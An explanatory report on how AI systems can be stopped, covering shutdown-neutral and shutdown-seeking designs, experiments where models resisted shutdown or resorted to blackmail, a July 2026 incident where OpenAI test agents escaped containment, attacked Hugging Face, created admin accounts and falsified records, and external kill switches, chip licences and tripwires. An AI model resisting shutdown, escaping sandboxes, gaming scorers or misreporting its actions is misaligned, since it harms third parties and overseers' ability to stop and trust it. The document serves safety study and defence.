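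In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind in small grid-like game worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that made the game longer. The researchers scored them on "neutrality", which was highest when an agent was equally likely to choose each possible length, and "usefulness", which compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

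Thorstad argues that this design greatly reduces performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or two in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two, while the neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still extend it only half the time and would average 50.5. Both agents can get perfect scores for usefulness, because usefulness is measured separately for each game length. Thorstad likens the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he would be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. He leaves open whether the loss of performance is acceptable, which depends partly on how much systems would otherwise resist shutdown.

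This drawback might be smaller if people decided how long the agent runs. The grid company only needs the agent to work well for as long as the engineers leave it on. But many real tasks involve choices that affect an agent's own running time. For example, an agent that maintains its own servers also keeps itself running. Nobody has shown that an approach that works for agents collecting coins in a small simulated grid would still work in training a superintelligence.

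### Putting the stop command above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues ask how large the reward for obedience must be for a system always to obey. Suppose the grid agent scores 1,000 points for obeying a stop command and 30 for each substation it improves. If disobeying let it improve one more substation, it would still obey, because 1,000 is more than 30. But it would ignore the command if it could then improve all forty, which would bring 1,200 points. Raising the reward for obedience to a million would only increase the number of substations needed to outweigh it.

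An infinite reward for obeying doesn't work either. Every plan that obeys would have an infinite score, whether it improves three substations or thirty, so the agent couldn't tell which plan was better. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a single scale can't represent a duty that no amount of other work may outweigh.

Their solution is to rank plans the way words are ordered in a dictionary, by first letter, and by second letter only if the first letters match. The agent would first check whether each plan obeys the current instruction about shutdown. It would compare the number of substations improved only among plans that do equally well on that check. Philosophers call this "lexical priority".

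Whether the system ranks shutting down above running also has to depend on whether a person has told it to stop. A system that always ranks shutdown highest will try to turn itself off while people need it, and one that always ranks running highest will resist being turned off. Training on people's choices may not teach the system to make this distinction. If the records leave out whether anyone had ordered a stop, the system will learn whichever preference was more common. Benavoli and colleagues therefore think it is more sensible to build in the priority of the stop command and let the system learn only its other preferences.

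They recognise that absolute rules often fail when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything could never drive to fetch coffee, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a stop command is easier because its meaning is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as an airline does by having a pilot ready when the autopilot disconnects. That is reasonable for a command that has already arrived, but the difficulty could return if the agent also had to protect its ability to obey future commands. Almost anything it did might change that ability by one part in a billion, and a strict ranking would put even that change ahead of all its other work.

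An absolute priority also gives great power to anyone who can forge the command. Benavoli and colleagues describe what a system should prefer, but leave the question of how to give a trained model those preferences for future work.

### A system that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second choice. Earlier papers by Jarryd Martin and colleagues and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson also considered systems that seek their own shutdown. Conitzer's proposal relies on the system trying to get its shutdown button pressed, which Thornley's conditions rule out.

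He compares the design to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high. The system would work inside two containers, one within the other, with a shutdown button between them. The outer container would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that any system with a dangerous ability could get out and reach the button. A system without such abilities could not get out and would settle for its second choice, doing the work people gave it.

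For example, the developers might worry that the system could gain unrestricted internet access. They could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits, and tell the system about the page. If the system ever gained that access, it could immediately use it to shut itself down, which is what it most wants. The developers would need a similar way for the system to shut itself down for every dangerous ability, including the ability to manipulate people.

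Conitzer acknowledges that this could go wrong in several ways. The system might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. It might waste its time looking for a way to shut down instead of working. A society could also come to depend on a system that suddenly shuts itself down after years of useful service.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous system, but it requires strong assumptions. Any set of abilities that makes a system dangerous must also enable it to escape from the inner container. The developers must improve their systems gradually, so that they test one that can reach the button before they build one that is dangerous. A system that can reach the button must press it at once. The developers must then "in fact immediately stop creating stronger AI at that point".

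The last assumption is about people, and Conitzer himself doubts it. A company whose expensive new system has just switched itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner container and try again. That might be justified if the company had studied the event and found that the ability involved was harmless. If it only makes the button harder to reach each time, it will eventually have a system that is dangerous but still can't reach the button, and the valve will have served no purpose. The design can provide a warning, but if a competitor is making progress, the company may lose a great deal by heeding it.

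Conitzer recommends using his proposal alongside other safeguards, and it could still be useful that way. But no known design guarantees that a superintelligence would accept being switched off. Perez goes further and concludes from this research that no design of the agent itself can guarantee a stop. The theorems don't prove this, because each depends on assumptions that a future system might not satisfy. But the grid company has to choose among existing designs, and even with a sound one, it couldn't be sure that training had produced the system it intended. If a failure to stop the system could black out a country, the company also needs external checks.

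## What tests and incidents have shown about stopping AI systems

Researchers can test whether today's AI systems accept a shutdown, but the results depend heavily on what else they have asked the system to do. In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that it would be shut down the next time it requested a problem. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, according to Thorstad.

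The researchers had not told the models in those runs to allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered the rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only when they told the model that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that the study included more than 100,000 runs and that the highest rate of interference was 97%, even though the model in that case was explicitly told not to interfere. This is higher than any of Thorstad's figures for models given such an instruction, probably because Schlatter and colleagues tried several wordings and positions for the instruction.

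Even a 2% failure rate would be high for the grid company. If it had to stop its agent once a week, it could expect about one failed stop a year.

### Conflicting instructions

A model in this experiment has two orders that it can't both obey, because it can't finish the problems if it lets the shutdown happen. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argue that the resistance comes from this conflict and not from a drive to survive. They rebuilt the experiment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times:

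| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the problems | 100% |

This test was stricter than Schlatter's, since the model passed only if it went straight to the request that would shut it down. Many of the failures in the first version were fairly harmless, such as trying to hand in the answers early. But in the second version, where it was clear that the model had to comply, it still tried to disable the shutdown in some runs.

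The version with a replacement is the best evidence against a survival drive, because such a drive should be strongest there. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the two clearest sets of instructions, in 500 runs of each. But as with Armstrong's thousand checked answers, a thousand runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and they cover only this test and this wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that resistance could return in a modified version.

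Gemini may also have thought the shutdown was part of the puzzle. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply at once, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. It did so in 89% of the failures in the version with an advance warning.

Schlatter's team has replied that it never claimed the models wanted to survive, and it agrees that they resisted largely to finish the task. It also points out that the strongest instruction did not eliminate resistance in every model. It argues that people can always find a wording that removes a particular behaviour, so finding one tells us little about what a model will do under other wordings. The team says it found the resistance on roughly its second attempt, without a long search for instructions that would produce it.

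The two groups therefore disagree less about what happened than about how much it matters. An agent that ignores a stop command to finish a job is just as hard to stop as one that ignores it to preserve itself. Russell's point about fetching the coffee applies equally to finishing maths problems. But the cause affects the remedy. The grid company can fix an unclear instruction by rewriting it, as long as it notices the conflict beforehand. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that this is hard, because nobody can be sure that an agent's instructions cover every situation it will meet.

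Thorstad gives further reasons not to treat the study as evidence that a system would resist during a catastrophe. The study involved one kind of task and no serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted after clear instructions came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but much less so for the runs without them.

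### Why the rates differ so much

The most famous example of a model resisting shutdown comes from an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary situations in *The Shadow Self*. They tested 21 models as agents in 1,396 scenarios written by language models. The scenarios contained no harmful request and offered a safe way to solve the problem. In one, doctors at an overloaded hospital are waiting for summaries of patient records, and the agent could speed up the work by sending the records to an outside service. On average, the agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios, but in only 0.3% of those where the risky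 action was blackmail.

Anthropic's result shows that a model can resort to blackmail when a scenario both threatens it and gives it a secret to use. Chen and colleagues' figure suggests that this rarely happens in ordinary work, although they used another language model to judge the agents' actions.

Each scenario was built around a motive that might tempt an agent, and one of these motives was resisting shutdown or restrictions. The agents did something risky, such as deceiving people or disclosing private data, in 15.8% of the scenarios built on that motive. This figure does not measure the share of agents that kept running after somebody tried to switch them off.

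A test of newer models found even lower rates. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a company was about to end an AI training run to save money, and the model could either ask for an extension or disable the controls that would end it. Across all seven tasks, the models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

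Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. Most of the shortcuts had nothing to do with shutdown, so the 5.1% doesn't measure how often these models would resist being shut down.

The experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues helps to explain why Schlatter's rates were so high. When they blocked the approved way to finish the task, the models took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, compared with 4 of 210 when that way was open. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In most of Wiedermann-Möller's runs, the agent could do its job and obey the rules, whereas in Schlatter's experiment the shutdown itself blocked the only way to finish.

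In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle cut this to 4 of 18, as did reminding them of the policy. The grid company could take a similarly easy precaution by treating "I did not finish because you stopped me" as an acceptable end to a task. The agent would then have less reason to ignore a stop, but 4 failures in 18 runs is still far too many for the company to rely on this alone.

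### What an agent says about itself

A model's answer when asked whether it would accept a shutdown might be of little use in predicting what it would do, though asking is much easier than testing. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 judged risky actions ethical in 3.25% of cases but took them in about 20% when allowed to act.

An agent's report of its actions can also be misleading. In some of Wiedermann-Möller's runs, the agent broke a rule and then claimed to have followed it. One agent described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". The researchers don't conclude that this was deliberate deception, but a manager who relied on that report would have seen no reason to stop the agent.

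An AI system could also resist replacement by giving bad advice. *Existential Indifference* describes a test in which a model has to judge whether to replace an AI system with a newer one. The model takes the role of the old system in one version and of its possible replacement in the other. If it invents drawbacks to switching only when it is the old system, its advice favours its own survival. The grid company might never notice, because the recommendation to postpone the upgrade would look sensible.

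Using a second AI system to monitor the first might not make it easier to stop. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested the cause might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or patterns learned from human writing. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class this research as a stress test, so it may be weak evidence of how often an AI monitor would protect another system in normal use.

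### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

OpenAI had to stop real agents after they broke into Hugging Face. It had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. To see the models' full ability, it ran them without the filters and automatic reviews it uses in its public products. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

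The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training got past the limits on their internet access, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents in a test took administrator control of an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
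| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the service fail, and OpenAI took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI halted the tests and found evidence that its own agents were involved |
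| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system and says the company used AI to detect the intrusion. The company's AI tools then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened, according to SecurityBrief UK. Perez credits Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

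The attack also weakened because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, could not explain why so many ended then. OpenAI's halt can't have stopped the attack, because it came about a week after the attack was over.

### Why the halt came so late

OpenAI halted the tests about 23 days after its on-call staff had advised against stopping the earlier one. The staff may have taken the alert for normal activity, because a tool that detects hacking will raise alarms during a hacking test.

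But the responders already knew that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Knight Capital's staff had also received automatic warnings that nobody acted on.

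OpenAI acted on 5 July, but it stopped too little and restarted too soon. It took the damaged service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Two days later it resumed testing, and within about a day agents had found another way to reach the internet. Blocking the known weaknesses was a poor basis for restarting, because the test measured how well the agents could find new ones.

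Halting the tests on 20 July wasn't enough either, because the responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. So even if OpenAI had stopped all the original agents on 13 July, other agents could still have used what they left behind.

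OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. It then found one more version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI controlled the environment where the models ran, but it took nine days after the halt to find that last version.

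Withdrawing a public model can be much faster. After the US government's order in June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down one of the two models, according to a headline that Perez cites. But Anthropic only had to cut off access to models it offered as a service, not search its own network for accounts and programs the models had created.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

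Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the software flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. They worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had found the answers the test required, but they assumed the scoring software would also check how they had got them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

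Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents still ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

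This behaviour matches the experiments, in which agents were most likely to break rules when they had no permitted way to succeed. It doesn't look like an attempt to avoid being switched off, and some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many of the agents that joined the attack wrote in their reasoning that it went beyond their assigned task. At least one other agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

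The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. They falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined. They were trying to fool a test, but falsified records could also mislead someone deciding whether to stop an agent.

The investigation has important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could examine and was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of what its staff knew, and when, comes mostly from the company.

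OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Even if it is true, it offers limited reassurance, because a company may remove those safeguards when it tests a new model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside test environments. OpenAI now decides case by case which work with these models may resume, with tighter limits on network access and closer monitoring.

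### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez examined stopping in a much larger set of cases, about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. He had two language models from different laboratories classify the incidents, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, what was missing was mostly the technical means to stop the system in cases involving agents or physical harm, and mostly the legal or institutional authority in cases involving economic harm or harmful information.

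The 80% figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is. If an engineer switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, there may be no incident to report. Perez's cases are therefore better evidence about why stops fail than about how often people attempt them. OpenAI's case doesn't fit his usual pattern for agents. On 27 June the company had both the authority and the technical means to stop its test, but it lacked a shared understanding of what the alert meant.

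### What carries over to a superintelligence

These results show no simple trend as models become more capable, so they are not a reliable guide to how a superintelligence would behave. The three most capable models Schlatter tested resisted most, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke no rules in Wiedermann-Möller's tasks. Chen and colleagues compared eight models from one family and found that the smallest took the fewest risky actions, probably because it often failed to do anything useful. Among runs that solved the problem, risky actions were generally less common in larger models.

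Good test results will also mean less if a system can tell when it is in a test. Suppose a system would resist one real shutdown in five, but recognises 99% of tests and always complies when it does. In 1,000 tests it would resist about twice. The company would estimate a resistance rate of 0.2%, when the true rate is 20%.

There are early signs that models can recognise tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 runs out of 1,680 in which a model clearly mentioned that it might be in a test. In one, a Gemini model's reasoning included "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." The study doesn't show how often models recognised a test without mentioning it. A superintelligence would presumably be better at recognising tests and could leave fewer traces of it.

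The human failures in July carry over more easily to a superintelligent system, because they didn't depend on how intelligent the agents were. OpenAI staff saw an alert and let the test continue, and the company restarted its tests before it understood what the agents could do. A more capable system would give staff less time to respond and might produce less obvious warnings. OpenAI could at least reconstruct the attack afterwards from the tens of thousands of messages its agents had left.

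However, neither the experiments nor the July incident shows that a superintelligence would resist people who were trying to prevent a catastrophe. Thorstad is right to ask for evidence of that, but no experiment can safely provide it. The grid company could test whether its agent obeys on a simulated network, but it would still have to decide how much damage to plan for in case the agent behaved differently on the real one.

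## Checks that do not need the system's cooperation

The grid company can limit that damage with external checks, which have to work even if the agent resists them. A check is independent of the agent if the agent can't alter it, if it doesn't rely on information the agent controls, and if it doesn't share the agent's weaknesses.

A limit on how much load a power line may carry doesn't constrain an agent whose accounts let it edit the limit. If the control software relies on the agent's own reports of the load, the agent can underreport it and overheat the line, so the software should read meters that the agent can't write to. If the control software runs on the same server as the agent's harness, one break-in could compromise both.

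A check can also lose its independence after installation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts and falsified small parts of some of their own records. Any check that those accounts could reconfigure, or that relied on those records, was no longer independent of the agents.

### From the user's account to the power supply

Perez wants the law to require a working way to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it. The grid company, which rents its model from a supplier, has seven kinds of site. The times below are rough estimates for a company that has rehearsed each step. The chip licences are still only a design.

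| Where to stop it | What stops | How fast | Who controls it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | New tasks from staff | Minutes | The company or the model's supplier | The task already under way |
| Permissions and passwords | Changes made through the agent's accounts | Seconds, or when the current login expires | The company | Other accounts the agent has created |
| Tools | One kind of action, such as changing a setting | At the next request | The company | Commands already sent, and other tools with the same effect |
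| Network connections | Contact with the substations, the internet or the model | Seconds | The company | Programs already running on either side of the break |
| Cloud account | Every machine rented through that account | Minutes | The cloud provider | The company's own machines, and accounts elsewhere |
| Chips | All work on chips whose licence has run out | Minutes to days | Whoever issues the licences | Chips without the mechanism |
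| Electric power | Every machine on that supply | At once, or when the backup batteries run down | The building's operator | Machines in other buildings |

The stops lower in the table halt more of the agent's activity, but they also halt more unrelated activity, which can itself cause harm. A company that has prepared only the last stop will therefore hesitate to use it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC warns companies not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model, because these can fail or an attacker may bypass them. It also says written instructions to the agent are not enough by themselves. During a long task, software may compress the agent's earlier text to save space, which can remove an important prohibition.

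Much of the advice is about preparing ways to stop an agent before anyone needs them. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that each agent should have its own identity, separate from any person's, so the grid company can cancel the agent's access without locking out its engineers. Passwords should also expire as soon as is practical. If the agent's login lasts fifteen minutes, the company can end its access within that time by not renewing the login, even if nobody can reach the system that would cancel it. Better still, a separate program can add the password to each request, so the agent never has a password to copy.

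The NCSC says an agent should always work in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, machines and networks it can reach. The sandbox should block every network connection except those on an approved list. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, starting with unlimited access. At the strictest level, the model runs on the company's own machines with no outside connection. The grid company can't reach that level while it rents its model, because each request has to travel to the supplier.

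The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and says this may require more than ending the agent's own program. A company should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its link to the model. Without the model, the agent's program receives no new instructions. But a program that the agent wrote earlier and left on another server can keep running without the model, so the company has to find that program too.

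The NCSC also encourages companies to label their agents' traffic so that outsiders can trace it. If the traffic had been labelled in July, Hugging Face could have seen that the attacking agents were OpenAI's and called the company on the first day. An agent that wanted to hide might remove the label, so labelling helps more with accidents than with hostile systems.

The NCSC acknowledges that agents may find weaknesses in a sandbox and escape, and it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of each. It expects its advice to change as evidence accumulates. The recommendations are based on experience with ordinary cyber security and on recent incidents, and nobody has measured how well they work together against a capable agent.

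### Stopping unless somebody says to continue

Most ways of stopping an AI system require a person to notice a problem and send a command that reaches the system. A dead man's switch stops the system unless a person keeps acting, just as a train's brakes come on unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, suggests a power supply that cuts off an AI system unless people confirm, say every hour, that it may continue. The system gains nothing by blocking these confirmations, because it loses power without them.

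Confirming every hour takes 8,760 confirmations a year. If the operators miss one in a thousand because somebody is ill or a phone fails, they will shut the system down by mistake about nine times a year. They could confirm once a day instead, but a system that went wrong just after a confirmation would then have almost 24 hours to act. To stop it within a minute, they would need more than half a million confirmations a year, which only a program could send, and the program would keep sending them while the operators were asleep.

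A dead man's switch also doesn't assess whether the system is safe to keep running. It protects against a loss of contact between the operators and the system, but not against operators who confirm out of habit or because the system has persuaded them that all is well.

### Chips that need a licence

A stop built into chips would work in more cases than one applied to an account, because every AI system has to run on chips. But Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in an unknown location. He proposes instead to build thousands of small dead man's switches into each chip.

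Each of these switches, which he calls security blocks, would control an essential function of the chip, such as sending data in the right direction. A block works only while its allowance is above zero. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and each operation reduces it by one. To get more, the block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result as a licence. The block checks the signature using the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, and increases the allowance if the signature is valid. Because each request has a new random number, nobody can use a licence twice. If the authoriser stops signing, the allowance runs out and the chip stops producing usable results.

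Petrie's design would require an attacker to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, and then do the same to the next chip. In computer security, an attacker usually has to succeed only once. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

But if all 10,000 blocks have the same design, they all share its flaws, so Petrie would mix several designs, including some that use no cryptography. The signing keys are harder to duplicate safely. A thief who obtained them could license any chip that relies on them, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy would permanently disable those chips. Petrie would require several parties to act together to use the keys, store backups in different places, and give each batch of chips its own keys. These precautions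 are sensible, but a superintelligence trying to keep running would probably target the keys or the people who hold them rather than the blocks.

Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that an owner who loses the network connection has time to restore it or carry the licences in on a storage device. But a chip with a new three-day licence can run for three days after the authoriser decides to stop it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, described a much faster version to Hall, in which every data-centre chip must receive a message each minute or stop working. The authoriser could then stop a chip within a minute, but a minute's network failure would also stop it. Even this would be too slow for the grid company, whose agent can change all forty substations in less than a minute. Chip licences are better suited to stolen chips and to systems that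 need weeks of computing.

### What exists now, and who could abuse it

Nobody has built the chip that Petrie designed. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI through hardware and rated how close each is to use. Cloud providers can already suspend accounts, and often do. Off-switches inside chips and remote disablement still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. On that estimate, even if chipmakers had started in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, the switches would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034.

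A weaker version could come sooner. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed adding licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that runs them. He thought this possible within a year for chips with certain common security features, but someone with physical access to a chip might defeat it. Ansari notes that the H100 already checks that its firmware is genuine, but that Nvidia designed this protection for customers who share a data centre, not to stop an owner who wants to get round it.

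Some proposals would slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a fixed amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence keeps 1% of its normal performance. That slowdown would ruin a large training project, but 10,000 such chips could still do as much computing as 100 licensed ones, which might be enough to run a system that has already been trained.

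How secure the switches need to be depends on who attacks them. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for software flaws, and Ansari thinks existing techniques can deal with many of these. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack chips physically, though not on an industrial scale. Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect each block against such groups. Government laboratories could defeat individual chips, but repeating the work on thousands would cost too much even for governments. The greater danger is that a government inserts a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

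Ansari concludes that the switches don't have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough if tampering is not worthwhile for ordinary attackers and leaves evidence that inspectors can find if a government does it. International inspectors work this way with nuclear material, and it seems a reasonable standard for a treaty. It is much less useful for stopping a dangerous system, because inspectors who find a broken seal can't undo what the system did before they found it.

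Governments could also abuse the switches without breaking them. A country that controls the licences could disable another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, and Ansari expects many states to refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power can turn off. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can't shut down a reactor from abroad. One proposal would require a majority of a group of governments to approve each licence, but nobody has worked it out in detail. A faulty block could also stop legitimate work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how to prevent an AI system with harmful goals from using such a switch to shut down other AI systems.

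### Automatic tripwires

A tripwire is a rule that stops a system automatically when a particular event occurs. Turchin suggests stopping an AI system if its use of memory or energy jumps, if it tries to read or change its own code, or if it takes bait. As bait, the grid company could leave a password where the agent might find it, and the password's only function would be to set off an alarm when used. No legitimate task requires that password, so false alarms should be rare, and the alarm doesn't depend on anything the agent reports.

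According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, as long as customers aren't trying to disguise it. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are trying to. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives their false alarm rate.

Even with 95% accuracy, most of the software's alarms would be false because unauthorised training runs are rare, just as most of the engineer's objections to rare harmful plans would be wrong. If 20 of a cloud provider's 10,000 large jobs are unauthorised training runs, the software will catch 19 of them and also flag 499 legitimate jobs. An automatic cut-off would therefore mostly stop the jobs of customers who had done nothing wrong.

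Requiring several tripwires to agree reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more real emergencies. Suppose the grid company has three independent tripwires, each of which gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred and misses one real emergency in ten:

| When the agent stops | Unnecessary stops | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one tripwire fires | About 11 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
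| At least two fire | About one every 9 years | 28 in 1,000 |
| All three fire | About one every 2,700 years | 271 in 1,000 |

The middle row would be the best choice for most companies. A company whose agent could black out a country might accept 11 unnecessary stops a year, as long as each did little damage.

A tripwire would have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June, when on-call staff let it continue despite an alert. But a rule that reacted to hacking might have gone off all day during a hacking test, and the staff would soon have disabled it. OpenAI needed a rule that reacted to something the test never required, such as contact with an outside company.

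Turchin's most ambitious tripwire would monitor a system's thoughts for signs of what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", when a system that has seemed cooperative begins to act against the people who control it. Turchin argues that a system can't hide its intentions before it has thought of hiding them, so its first thought of doing so should be visible to anyone watching. He accepts that the opportunity to catch this thought might last only a millisecond, and that engineers can't yet read the internal workings of most neural networks. The tripwire would also miss a system that has misunderstood its instructions and sincerely pursues the wrong goal, because it would have no reason to hide its intentions.

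### Why adding layers may not help

Every check can fail, so it makes sense to have several. Suppose the grid company has three, and each fails one time in ten when the company needs it. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Turchin gives the same calculation for four layers, which would fail together one time in 10,000.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, such as the theft of an administrator's password that unlocks all three checks. The chance that all three fail is then 5% plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.1%. That is about one in 20, rather than the one in 1,000 the company expected.

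A fourth check of the same quality would lower the 5.1% only to 5.01%. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower it to 2.6%. So the company should probably pay for a second administrator with a separate password before it buys another monitoring tool.

The 5% is only an example, but common causes have disabled carefully engineered backups before. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside electricity. The plant had plenty of backup generators, but the tsunami that followed flooded most of them because too many were within its reach. Security agencies expect something similar with AI agents, warning that excessive privileges, unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability "can interact in unpredictable ways", according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. They still recommend layers of protection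 and strict limits on access.

Multiplying the chances also treats each failure as bad luck, a problem Turchin credits Yudkowsky with pointing out. Unlike an earthquake that knocks out a generator, a capable agent that gets past one layer may go on to study the next, or find a way round them all. Turchin nevertheless calculates that 30 measures, each with a 90% chance of failing, would all fail together only about 4% of the time. That is hard to believe for a superintelligence clever enough to defeat most of them one by one, because its intelligence would be a common cause of the failures.

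### The proof that containment is impossible

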